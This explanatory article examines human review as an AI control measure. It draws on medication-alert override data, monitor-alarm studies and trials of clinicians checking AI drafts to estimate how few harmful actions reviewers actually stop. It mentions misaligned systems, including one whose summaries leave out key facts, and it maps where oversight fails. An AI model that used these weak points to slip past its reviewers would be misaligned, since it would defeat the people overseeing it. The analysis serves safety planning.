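# Clinicians and operators as auditors of AI systems: how much reliable human review there is

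## What does a safety plan ask of the people who check an AI system's work?

In human review of AI, a person examines what an AI system has produced, or is about to do, before it takes effect. Hospitals use it when a doctor signs an order that software has drafted, and military command centres use it when an operator confirms an automated system's recommendation. Both use review mainly to catch ordinary errors. Some AI safety researchers want to use it for the harder task of guarding against an AI system that may be misaligned, meaning it may have aims its developers did not intend. They rely on trusted people to find and stop the system's harmful actions. Measures meant to keep harm low even if the system has such aims are called AI control.

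A developer might deploy a system suspected of being misaligned because it is useful and no test has settled the suspicion. Reviewers can then stop a harmful action before anyone is hurt. They may also find evidence that the system is misaligned, and one confirmed case could be reason enough to withdraw it.

People cannot check everything, partly because of how current AI systems work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an AI agent as a language model running in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and starts again. The surrounding software can pause the loop at an approval checkpoint until a person agrees. But the loop can produce steps much faster than anyone can read them, and the report's list of concerning failures includes oversight that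 saturates faster than people can intervene. Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Programmers can often test an agent's code automatically, whereas legal work needs a qualified practitioner to assess it. Medicine is mostly like law in this respect. Judging whether a dose suits a particular patient takes someone who knows about both dosing and that patient, and few such people in hospitals have time to spare.

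An audit is an examination of one AI output or action by a person who can stop or correct it. The audit budget is the number of audits that the available people can do properly in a given time. Suppose a doctor has two hours a day for audits and needs four minutes to check one order against the patient's record. Her budget is 30 audits a day, so if the AI system drafts 600 orders a day, she can audit 5 percent of them. If she instead clicked through all 600 in the same two hours, the hospital's log would show 600 approvals, but she would have spent only twelve seconds on each order, too little time to check it against the record.

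In a safety plan, a trusted auditor is a reviewer whose judgement the planners assume is reliable and independent of the AI system. That assumption can be wrong even if the reviewer is honest and competent.

### Two reviewers at work

A hospital doctor between two patients may have to check an antibiotic order that an AI system has drafted from the notes and laboratory results. With the next patient already waiting, she has to recall who this patient is, whether the kidneys can cope with the dose and whether there is an allergy. But she may have examined the patient herself, she can quickly open the record, and she can usually cancel the order until a nurse gives the drug.

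In a command centre, software classifies an object on an operator's display and recommends a response. The operator may have minutes or seconds to approve it, and if he waits too long, it will be too late to decide. He cannot go and look at the object, and most of what he knows about it has come through the same sensors and software that produced the recommendation. Armed forces have their own rules on human judgement in such decisions.

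### What the planners assume

A plan that relies on either of these people takes four things for granted.

A safety plan assumes that reviewers have enough time for the cases sent to them. Whether they do depends on the workload, so the assumption can hold on a quiet morning and fail that evening with the same staff.

It also assumes high sensitivity, which is the share of harmful cases shown to a reviewer that the reviewer recognises as harmful. A medical degree doesn't establish that a reviewer has high sensitivity, because a doctor may know that two drugs interact and still miss the pair on a long list.

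The reviewer's judgement must be independent as well. If she reads only the AI system's summary of the record, and the summary leaves out the allergy, her approval adds no information. Her judgement may still not be independent when she has the full record open, because people tend to accept an automated system's suggestions without checking them enough. Researchers call this automation bias and have measured it in trials with clinicians.

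Finally, the reviewer needs the authority and the time to stop the action. An operator who recognises a mistake after the system has acted is too late to prevent it. A reviewer can also have less authority in practice than on paper, for instance when a junior doctor would have to defend every refusal to a superior.

People writing about ordinary medical AI, without misaligned systems in mind, have arrived at a similar list. In a commentary summarised by Duke Health's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that a clinician's involvement alone does not make oversight meaningful. They name four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and a practical ability to intervene. A hospital that supplies the knowledge, time and authority still has to measure the resulting sensitivity, which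 is the share of the system's errors that clinicians catch.

### The basic formula

The assumptions combine into one line of arithmetic:

*share of harmful actions stopped = coverage × sensitivity × probability that the reviewer can still act*

Coverage is the share of harmful actions that reach a human reviewer. It can differ from the share of all actions that people audit. If the doctor above picks her 30 orders at random, she will see about 5 percent of the harmful ones. If screening software picks the 30 most suspicious orders, coverage may be much higher, provided the software is reasonably good at identifying harmful orders.

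If coverage is 0.5, sensitivity is 0.6 and the probability that the reviewer can still act is 0.9, review stops 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27 of harmful actions. Out of 100 harmful actions, 50 reach a reviewer, who recognises 30 as harmful and stops 27. Of the 73 that go ahead, nobody looked at 50, the reviewer approved 20, and she recognised 3 too late.

Nearly three quarters of the harm gets through, even though none of the three inputs seems disastrous. Even a reviewer who never missed anything would stop only 45 of the 100, because half never reach her. Raising one input can also lower another. With a fixed number of staff, a hospital can double coverage by sending each reviewer twice as many cases, but she then has half as much time for each. If sensitivity drops from 0.6 to 0.3 as a result, the same amount of harm gets through as before.

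The multiplication is valid only if each figure describes the cases left over from the step before. If the harmful orders that reach the reviewer are subtle, a sensitivity measured on blatant errors does not apply. This mistake is easy to make because the available figures tend to come from different studies in different settings.

### Why rare harm makes review harder to judge

Sensitivity concerns only the harmful cases. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer lets through. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. The table shows an invented hospital where reviewers examine 1,000 AI-drafted orders at a base rate of 1 percent, with a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 90 percent.

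| | Reviewer flags the order | Reviewer approves the order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful orders | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless orders | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All orders | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The reviewers flag 105 orders and are right about 6 of them. Their positive predictive value, the share of alerts (here, reviewers' flags) that point to a real problem, is 6/105, or just under 6 percent. If harm were ten times rarer, with 10 harmful orders in 10,000, equally accurate reviewers would still flag 6 harmful orders but also 999 harmless ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to about 0.6 percent. Every false flag causes extra work or delay, such as a phone call to the pharmacy, a late dose or a few minutes of auditing time. The same arithmetic applies when software raises the alerts, which is one reason clinicians override so many of them.

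Overall accuracy is a poor guide in these conditions. The reviewers in the table make the right decision on 897 of 1,000 orders, while a colleague who approved every order without reading it would be right on 990. A hospital that graded its staff by accuracy would therefore rate that colleague above the reviewers.

### What regulators expect of human review

Official bodies already rely on human review of AI in health care, though with ordinary failures in mind. In the European Union, the main provision is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for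 anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws, including medical-device law.

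Of the four assumptions, Article 14 addresses authority best, by providing for both a power to override and a stop button. But it sets no minimum sensitivity and no limit on how many cases one person may oversee. It requires separate confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For a drafted prescription, the safeguard for independence is awareness of automation bias, but a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still be subject to it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point out that the Act divides responsibility for mitigating the bias unevenly between the companies that provide a system and the organisations that deploy it.

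In the United States, the issue comes up indirectly, in deciding which software counts as a medical device. Software that supports clinical decisions is not regulated as a device if it meets four criteria in the statute. One is that the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a guidance document that it reissued on 29 January. According to FDA (2026), software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis. FDA adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations for the same reason. For example, it does not intend to enforce device requirements on a program that estimates a patient's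 risk of future cardiovascular events from a few standard measurements and otherwise meets the criteria, but a program that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours remains a regulated device.

The guidance is not binding, and software that fails the test is still legal but regulated as a device. Even so, a national regulator has accepted that the first assumption, that there is enough time, tends to fail in urgent work. Operators normally work under that urgency, as emergency doctors often do.

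FDA's idea of independence is also narrower than the one a control plan needs. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling supply the material for the review, including the required inputs, the data behind the algorithm, and any missing or corrupted values. That is sensible for software that might simply make mistakes. But if the system might have aims of its own, its explanations also need checking, and the auditor would have to consult the patient's record directly.

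The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance put the protection of human autonomy first because people must remain in control of medical decisions, according to UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021). Practice lags behind this principle. In July 2026 Hans Kluge, the organisation's director for Europe, said that two-thirds of the 53 countries in his region were already using AI diagnostics, according to WAM's *WHO warns of AI governance gap in European hospitals* (2026). Only one country in four offers AI training to health workers once they are in the workforce.

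### The charge that oversight is symbolic

In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint published in *The Lancet* on 6 June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues reject human oversight of medical AI in its present form, describing it "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They give three reasons. AI can amplify existing inequities on a larger scale than any earlier tool could. Some harms fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and a single reviewer presumed to be neutral is badly placed to notice them. Clinicians also work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning the algorithm's output.

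If the last reason is right, the sensitivity in the formula is low in practice because audits are short. The second reason also matters because a reviewer sees one patient at a time, so a harm that shows only as a pattern across hundreds of patients may look acceptable in every audit.

The viewpoint that calls human review "symbolic" is an argument that draws more on social and political theory than on new measurements. The term also doesn't specify how many harmful actions reviewers catch. A review process that stops 27 in 100 is a poor guarantee, but it still protects 27 patients. The viewpoint does cite studies in which clinicians deferred to an algorithm despite conflicting information in front of them, and studies of that kind are needed to establish how low reviewers' sensitivity is.

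*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), an analysis in *The BMJ*, describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while the AI tool marks it as highly suspicious for cancer. She has full authority to override the tool, but accepting its output is quicker and safer for her. If she accepts it, the patient may go through unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision and reassure the patient, and she faces liability for the delay if the tool proves right.

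Abulibdeh and colleagues would move that liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and would give communities the power to suspend harmful systems. Neither change would give anyone more time for audits. Their argument is most persuasive for many low- and middle-income countries, where clinicians look after very large numbers of patients with little time and few diagnostic resources. They argue that a safety plan that assumes a reviewer is always available is unrealistic there, and possibly more dangerous than having no such plan.

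## Why do clinicians override most computer alerts?

Hospitals already use software that interrupts doctors with warnings about their prescriptions, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. When the software flags an order as possibly dangerous, the doctor has to decide whether there is really a problem. This resembles the task of an auditor who reviews orders flagged by screening software, although here the software is checking the doctor. Researchers have records of well over a million of doctors' decisions about these warnings.

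### From rule to override

A medication alert starts with a rule, for instance that two particular drugs are dangerous together. Suppliers maintain databases of these rules, which hospitals connect to the software doctors use to order drugs. If a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who already takes the blood thinner warfarin, the software finds the pair in the database and warns about bleeding. Other rules check the order against the patient's allergies, age or kidney function, the usual dose, or similar drugs the patient already takes.

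An active alert is a pop-up that holds up the order until the doctor clicks a button or gives a reason for going ahead. A passive alert is a line of text beside the order that the doctor can ignore. An override is a decision to dismiss the alert and continue with the order.

When doctors override an active alert, they often pick a reason from a menu. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that the most common reasons were "will monitor" and the patient's previous tolerance of the drug. Both can be good reasons, but they are also quick to select, so the hospital's log looks the same whether the doctor considered the warning or just wanted to dismiss it.

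A rule also uses only a few recorded facts. It can match two drug names, but it doesn't account for a doctor's plan to repeat a blood test on Thursday.

### How many alerts do clinicians override?

The most recent pooled estimate of how often clinicians override drug-interaction alerts is 79.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7 percent). It comes from *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review of 44 studies, 25 of which reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode the alerts. The review is a preprint that was submitted to a journal in November 2025. The preprint server still labelled it as unreviewed in March 2026, and no peer-reviewed version seems to have appeared since.

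An earlier meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), pooled 16 articles and estimated an average override rate of 90 percent, with a confidence interval of 85 to 95 percent. The two reviews' intervals barely overlap, but this is weak evidence that clinicians have become more receptive to alerts, because the reviews pooled different sets of studies. Chance explained almost none of the variation between studies in the 2024 analysis, and rates in the newer review's individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, so a particular hospital's rate can easily fall outside it.

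Override rates depend partly on how overrides are counted. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied passive alerts in a Seoul emergency department. Their earlier work used the computer log and reported an override rate of 61.9 percent. When they read the patients' records, they found that many doctors had removed an order after an alert and then prescribed the same thing again. They counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override, and the rate rose to 92.9 percent. Part of the rise has other causes, since they chose alerts that doctors often override and the hospital had changed its rule database, but the log had still recorded some alerts as successes when the patient's treatment had not changed.

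### An override is not necessarily a miss

The override rate counts alerts that clinicians were right to dismiss together with alerts they should have followed. Suppose two clinicians each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 100 point to a real problem. Clinician A examines every alert and correctly dismisses the other 900, while Clinician B dismisses 900 without reading them. Both have an override rate of 90%.

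| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems acted on | 100 | 10 |
| Real problems dismissed | 0 | 90 |
| Irrelevant alerts dismissed | 900 | 810 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 100% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 10% |

A and B have the same override rate, although A catches everything and B catches almost nothing. Checking whether the overrides were appropriate helps less than one might expect. A hospital that audited B's overrides would find nine in ten justified, because most of the alerts were irrelevant.

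The doctors in Seoul show a milder version of the same pattern. Park and colleagues had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse assess 382 alerts against the patients' records, and the panel considered only 28 clinically relevant. The doctors had overridden 355 alerts, and the panel agreed with 340 of those decisions, or 96 percent. But the other 15 overrides were all of relevant alerts, so the doctors had followed 13 of the 28 relevant alerts, a sensitivity of about 46 percent. Following every alert would not have been safe either, since in 8 cases a doctor followed an irrelevant alert and the panel judged that response wrong.

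The 46 percent is a rough figure because it is based on only 28 relevant alerts. Allowing for chance alone, the true value could be anywhere from about 30 to 64 percent. The sample covered 20 frequently overridden alerts and excluded drug interactions. Because the alerts were passive, some doctors may never have looked at them. The panel members often disagreed before they settled each case by discussion. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded well, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

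Nanji and colleagues conducted a much larger study, one of the 23 that Poly and colleagues reviewed. In outpatient prescribing, clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 52.6 percent. Nanji and colleagues checked 600 of the overrides against patients' charts and judged about 53 percent of them appropriate. If that share held for all the overrides, roughly 39,000 were inappropriate.

Calculating a miss rate also requires the number of relevant alerts that clinicians accepted, which nobody counted. If all 74,594 accepted alerts were relevant, clinicians dismissed at least 39,000 of some 113,600 alerts that they should have followed, or about a third. The share is larger if some accepted alerts were irrelevant. Not all of these alerts warned of danger to a patient, because some only proposed a substitute from a list of preferred drugs.

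Results vary widely across other studies. In those that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent. For drug interaction alerts alone, Poly and colleagues found that between 0 and 95 percent of overrides were judged appropriate. Careless judging is unlikely to explain these differences, since kappa was between 0.79 and 0.97 in the studies that reported it. But each team wrote its own criteria and applied them to its own set of alerts. A team that accepts "will monitor" as a sufficient reason will find fewer inappropriate overrides than a team that checks whether anyone did the monitoring. No single miss rate from these studies can therefore be used in a safety plan as a clinician's sensitivity.

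### Poor alerts or worn-down attention?

Clinicians may dismiss alerts because the alerts are poor, or because the volume has worn down their attention. People planning for safety need to know which. If the alerts are poor and clinicians' judgement is intact, better screening software would solve much of the problem. If their attention is worn down, they will dismiss good alerts along with bad ones. People usually call this loss of attention alert fatigue, and often use the term to explain any high override rate.

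There is plenty of evidence that many alerts deserve to be dismissed. In the Seoul sample, 93 percent were irrelevant to the patient. Many alerts also raise an issue the doctor has already considered. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts that use a patient's genetic data to warn about common painkillers. Clinicians were more likely to override these alerts if the patient had taken the drug before, and more likely to accept them if the last prescription was more than about 400 days old. This is reasonable if the patient had no problems with the drug last time.

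Timing also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one doctor described opening a chart with a specific goal and being prompted to update the patient's resuscitation status, which wasn't a priority at that moment. Another participant reported no fatigue because the system's alerts weren't useful enough for anyone to rely on. Someone in that position could override nearly every alert without feeling fatigued.

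But more than half of the physicians surveyed for *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* admitted that they occasionally dismiss alerts without reading them properly. This isn't always a mistake, because an experienced doctor may recognise a familiar warning at a glance, but she has no way of noticing if this one is different.

### Does the response get worse as alerts increase?

If receiving many alerts makes clinicians pay less attention to them, clinicians who receive more alerts should respond to a smaller share. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested this in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccines or cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical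 clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. This is a relative drop, for example from 20 percent to 14 percent. Acceptance was also 10 percent lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same reminder for the same patient within a year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert overrode its repeats 99.9 percent of the time.

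The number of patients or visits clinicians had each year made no detectable difference to how often they overrode alerts. Time pressure could still be a cause, because a yearly total mostly reflects how much someone works at the organisation, and Ancker and colleagues had no data on interruptions or on how rushed clinicians were.

Ancker and colleagues also looked for desensitisation, a decline in the response to a particular alert as people get used to it. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak in response followed by a drop, and many patients seen late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to settle whether desensitisation occurs, and the researchers cite an earlier study in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

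The study's main result fits the explanation that frequent alerts wear down clinicians' attention, but it fits nearly as well with clinicians sensibly dismissing unhelpful alerts. The study compared different clinicians, not the same clinician on quiet and busy days. Clinicians who receive more reminders per visit may be receiving worse ones, and repeated reminders are often uninformative. Nobody checked which overrides were appropriate, so the additional overrides could all have been good decisions.

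A smaller study they cite gives more direct evidence that additional alerts are associated with actual mistakes. Expert reviewers examined charts to identify inappropriate overrides of warfarin interaction alerts, and the only factor associated with these overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time.

A fall in the override rate after a hospital removes irrelevant alerts is also hard to interpret. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, a children's hospital did this and its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent. The pharmacists may have been paying more attention, but the rate could have fallen this much without any change in their behavior. If they overrode 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86 percent, and accept the same 70 as before.

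### Alarms at the bedside

Bedside monitors, which sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level goes outside set limits, allow a more direct measurement. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms for clinical conditions, 87.1 percent in intensive care and 99.0 percent on the general ward were not actionable.

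They then timed how long nurses outside the room took to check on the patient after a potentially critical alarm, and grouped these times by how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had in the previous two hours.

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters answered within |
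|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the median response took ten times as long after 80 or more such alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. In a safety plan, delays like these make it less likely that the reviewer can still act in time.

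The study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or for how ill the children were. The top group in intensive care contained only 27 alarms. A nurse who has checked on the same child many times for nothing also has some reason to expect that the next alarm won't need action either, so her slower response is partly reasonable.

*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, 2017) was a larger study at the same hospital that did adjust for several factors at once. It covered 551 hours of care for 100 children by 38 nurses. The nurses took over ten minutes on average to respond, but they responded to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*.

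Nurses' responses to alarms slowed by 15 percent with each hour of the shift. At that rate, a response that takes six minutes at the start takes twelve after five hours. An alarm presumably deserves as much attention late in a shift as early in it, so this part of the delay looks more like fatigue than judgement. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues, which is harder to interpret because the experienced nurses may have been more worn down or better at recognising harmless alarms.

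No child was harmed by a slow response, and Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses had predicted well which alarms would matter. But only about half a percent of the more than 11,000 alarms were actionable, so a delay could have been serious in fewer than 60 cases. That is too few to show that the nurses' predictions would stay accurate over years of work.

### Measuring alert fatigue

Researchers could separate the two explanations more easily if they agreed on how to measure alert fatigue, but most reviews of the subject don't define a measure. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated a criterion for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which assumes that more alerts cause more fatigue. Ten of the 22 reviews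 reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses. A hospital would first have experts judge a sample of responses to establish a baseline. It would repeat this over time, adjust for other influences such as a busy winter, and look for a statistically significant drop that persists. If clinicians responded appropriately to 80 percent of alerts in the first months and to 65 percent from then on, the extent of the fatigue would be 15 percentage points. Clinician A in the example above would show no fatigue, despite her 90 percent override rate.

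The proposal is hypothetical, and nobody has yet validated it. It also needs a baseline from before alert fatigue set in. Without one, a hospital whose staff have been clicking through pop-ups for ten years might find a steady rate of appropriate responses and wrongly conclude that fatigue was not a problem.

Ray and colleagues also suggest comparing types of alert. If clinicians have stopped paying attention to alerts in general, they would override every type at a similar rate, and the most relevant type would have the most inappropriate overrides. In Nanji and colleagues' outpatient data, the override rate ranged from 24 percent for one kind of drug-class warning to 85 percent for suggested substitutes from the preferred list. Clinicians overrode 60 percent of drug-interaction alerts, but only 12 percent of those overrides were appropriate, one of the lowest shares for any type.

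Ray and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians underestimated drug-interaction warnings in particular, because of misjudgement or poor alert design. If so, the remedy would be to show more clearly how severe an interaction is. Reducing the number of warnings might prevent few of those mistakes and could remove some important warnings.

Comparing override rates across alert types is useful but not decisive. Tired clinicians may still recognise an allergy warning by its layout and dismiss other alerts, which would make override rates differ by type. Rates could also be similar without any fatigue if all the types of alert were equally poor.

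### A reviewer who receives few, well-chosen cases

Under a control plan, auditors would ideally get a short list of cases in which a real problem is fairly likely, and time to examine each one, rather than thousands of mostly irrelevant pop-ups. None of the studies above tested that arrangement. In Seoul about 7 percent of the alerts were relevant, and on the Philadelphia ward 1 percent of the alarms were actionable. Estimating a reviewer's sensitivity on a list where, say, half the cases are harmful would require extrapolating far beyond those conditions.

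The evidence favours keeping the list short and free of repeats. The quick response to lethal-rhythm alarms also suggests that people who ignore most signals can still react to one they have learned to trust. But those alarms are labelled as urgent, and a harmful order drafted by an AI system may look like any other. Going to the bedside quickly is also simpler than judging correctly whether a dose is wrong.

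Alert studies mostly record decisions that clinicians make in the middle of other work, so an override rate of 80 percent doesn't imply that an auditor with four minutes per case would approve 80 percent of harmful orders. A doctor who dismisses an alert is also usually sticking to her own plan, while an auditor reviewing an AI system's order has no decision of her own to defend. The auditor may find it easier to object, or she may defer to the system, and override rates don't show which.

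It is also uncertain whether better responses to alerts would make patients safer. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, of which only five assessed clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review with searches up to the end of 2024, found eight eligible controlled studies and describes the effect on patients as unproven.

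Shortening the list of alerts usually means that the software misses some harmful cases it would otherwise have flagged. Suppose a hospital halves its alerts and loses a fifth of the relevant ones. Coverage falls to 80 percent of what it was, so sensitivity on the remaining alerts has to rise by a quarter to prevent the same amount of harm. For the doctors in Seoul, that would mean going from 46 to 58 percent. Fewer alerts might achieve that if the doctors had been paying less attention because there were so many. But if they dismissed the 15 relevant alerts because they misjudged them, the hospital would be worse off with fewer alerts.

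## How often do clinicians catch an AI error they are asked to review?

Several experiments have put clinicians in roughly the position of an auditor. Researchers show them AI outputs with errors in known places and count how many they miss. This gives a more direct estimate of sensitivity than override records can. Clinicians caught from about one in five errors to about nine in ten, depending on the task, the reviewer and the kind of error.

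### Draft replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software drafts a reply to a patient's message, and the doctor is supposed to read, correct and send it. Biro and colleagues simulated this work in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington and gave each 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies.

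Four of the 18 drafts contained a serious error. One had a typo in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that each of the four flawed drafts got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, a physician missed two thirds of them, a sensitivity of about 33 percent. One physician handled all four properly. Only five (25 percent) flagged the missed ketoacidosis, and with so few physicians, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 47 percent.

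Seven to nine of the physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four edited each draft without correcting the error. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have counted these physicians as careful reviewers.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers pilots in real clinics where clinicians used few of the AI drafts and had to edit nearly all of those before sending them. Patients therefore rarely received an unedited draft. But the drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so some of the editing may have been trimming, and an edit rate doesn't show whether the edits removed any errors.

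Biro and colleagues used fictitious patients, and doctors might have read the drafts more carefully if they had known the patient or feared for a real one. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were seriously wrong, so the physicians had far more chances to become suspicious than they would with a system that rarely fails. After the exercise, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75 percent considered them safe to use.

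All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. Some may have missed it because they lacked the knowledge or read the patient's message in a hurry. These misses still count when estimating sensitivity, because the dangerous reply went out either way, but they can't be blamed on the AI draft without knowing their cause.

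### Wrong diagnostic advice

Qazi and colleagues did use a comparison group, and their physicians were better prepared. In 2025 they ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, including how to evaluate output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Under their protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were to be subtle and clinically significant but identifiable by a trained doctor.

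In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, assessors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They scored the diagnoses the physician had considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Scores were 14.0 percentage points lower in the group with flawed advice (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 points).

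That gap is an average over all six cases, but only three had flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Only about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop was presumably larger among those who did.

Estimating the share of errors that physicians caught takes some guesswork. In the preprint, physicians with error-free advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for those whose advice was sometimes flawed. If the second group matched the first group's rate on its three sound cases, it was right in about 62 percent of the flawed ones, or about 54 percent using the preprint's adjusted difference. These figures probably overstate how often physicians caught errors, because a physician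 could reach the right diagnosis without ever opening the flawed recommendation.

Both groups received advice, so the 14 points combine the harm done by wrong advice with the help that right advice would have given. There is some evidence that the missing help was small. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an earlier randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent, even though the model alone scored 92 percent. If right advice adds two points, most of the 14 came from the harm done by wrong advice. But the two trials used different physicians and cases, and a ready-made recommendation may help more than a chatbot that the physician has to question.

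Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu responded to the trial by arguing that the effect resembles that of any wrong information. A doctor may also go along with a colleague's mistaken diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* offers some support for their point, describing a study in which physicians were more likely to accept correct diagnostic suggestions than to reject incorrect ones. Whether they saw the incorrect suggestions earlier or later did not affect how readily they accepted the next ones.

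A control arm with wrong human advice could settle the disagreement. A third group of physicians would read the same flawed recommendations, attributed to a colleague instead of ChatGPT. If their scores fell as far as those of the ChatGPT group, the cause would be exposure to a plausible wrong answer, and telling doctors to distrust AI would not address it. In that case, a hospital would do better to have doctors reach their own view before they see any suggestion, and it should expect a wrong second opinion from a colleague to mislead them just as easily. If scores fell further with ChatGPT's name on the advice, doctors would be trusting the advice more because it came from AI, and correcting that would help. If scores fell less with ChatGPT's name, doctors would already be discounting AI advice.

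A fourth group with no advice would separate the harm done by wrong advice from the effect of losing right advice. Without such groups, the trial is good evidence that flawed AI advice leads to worse diagnoses than sound AI advice, but weak evidence about why. Sánchez grades a finding like this as a "signal", which suggests a hypothesis without establishing it, because the trial lacked the comparison that the inference needs.

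Even if Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection is right, a safety plan that used these physicians as auditors would have to count the errors they accepted, whether they did so out of deference to machines or ordinary suggestibility.

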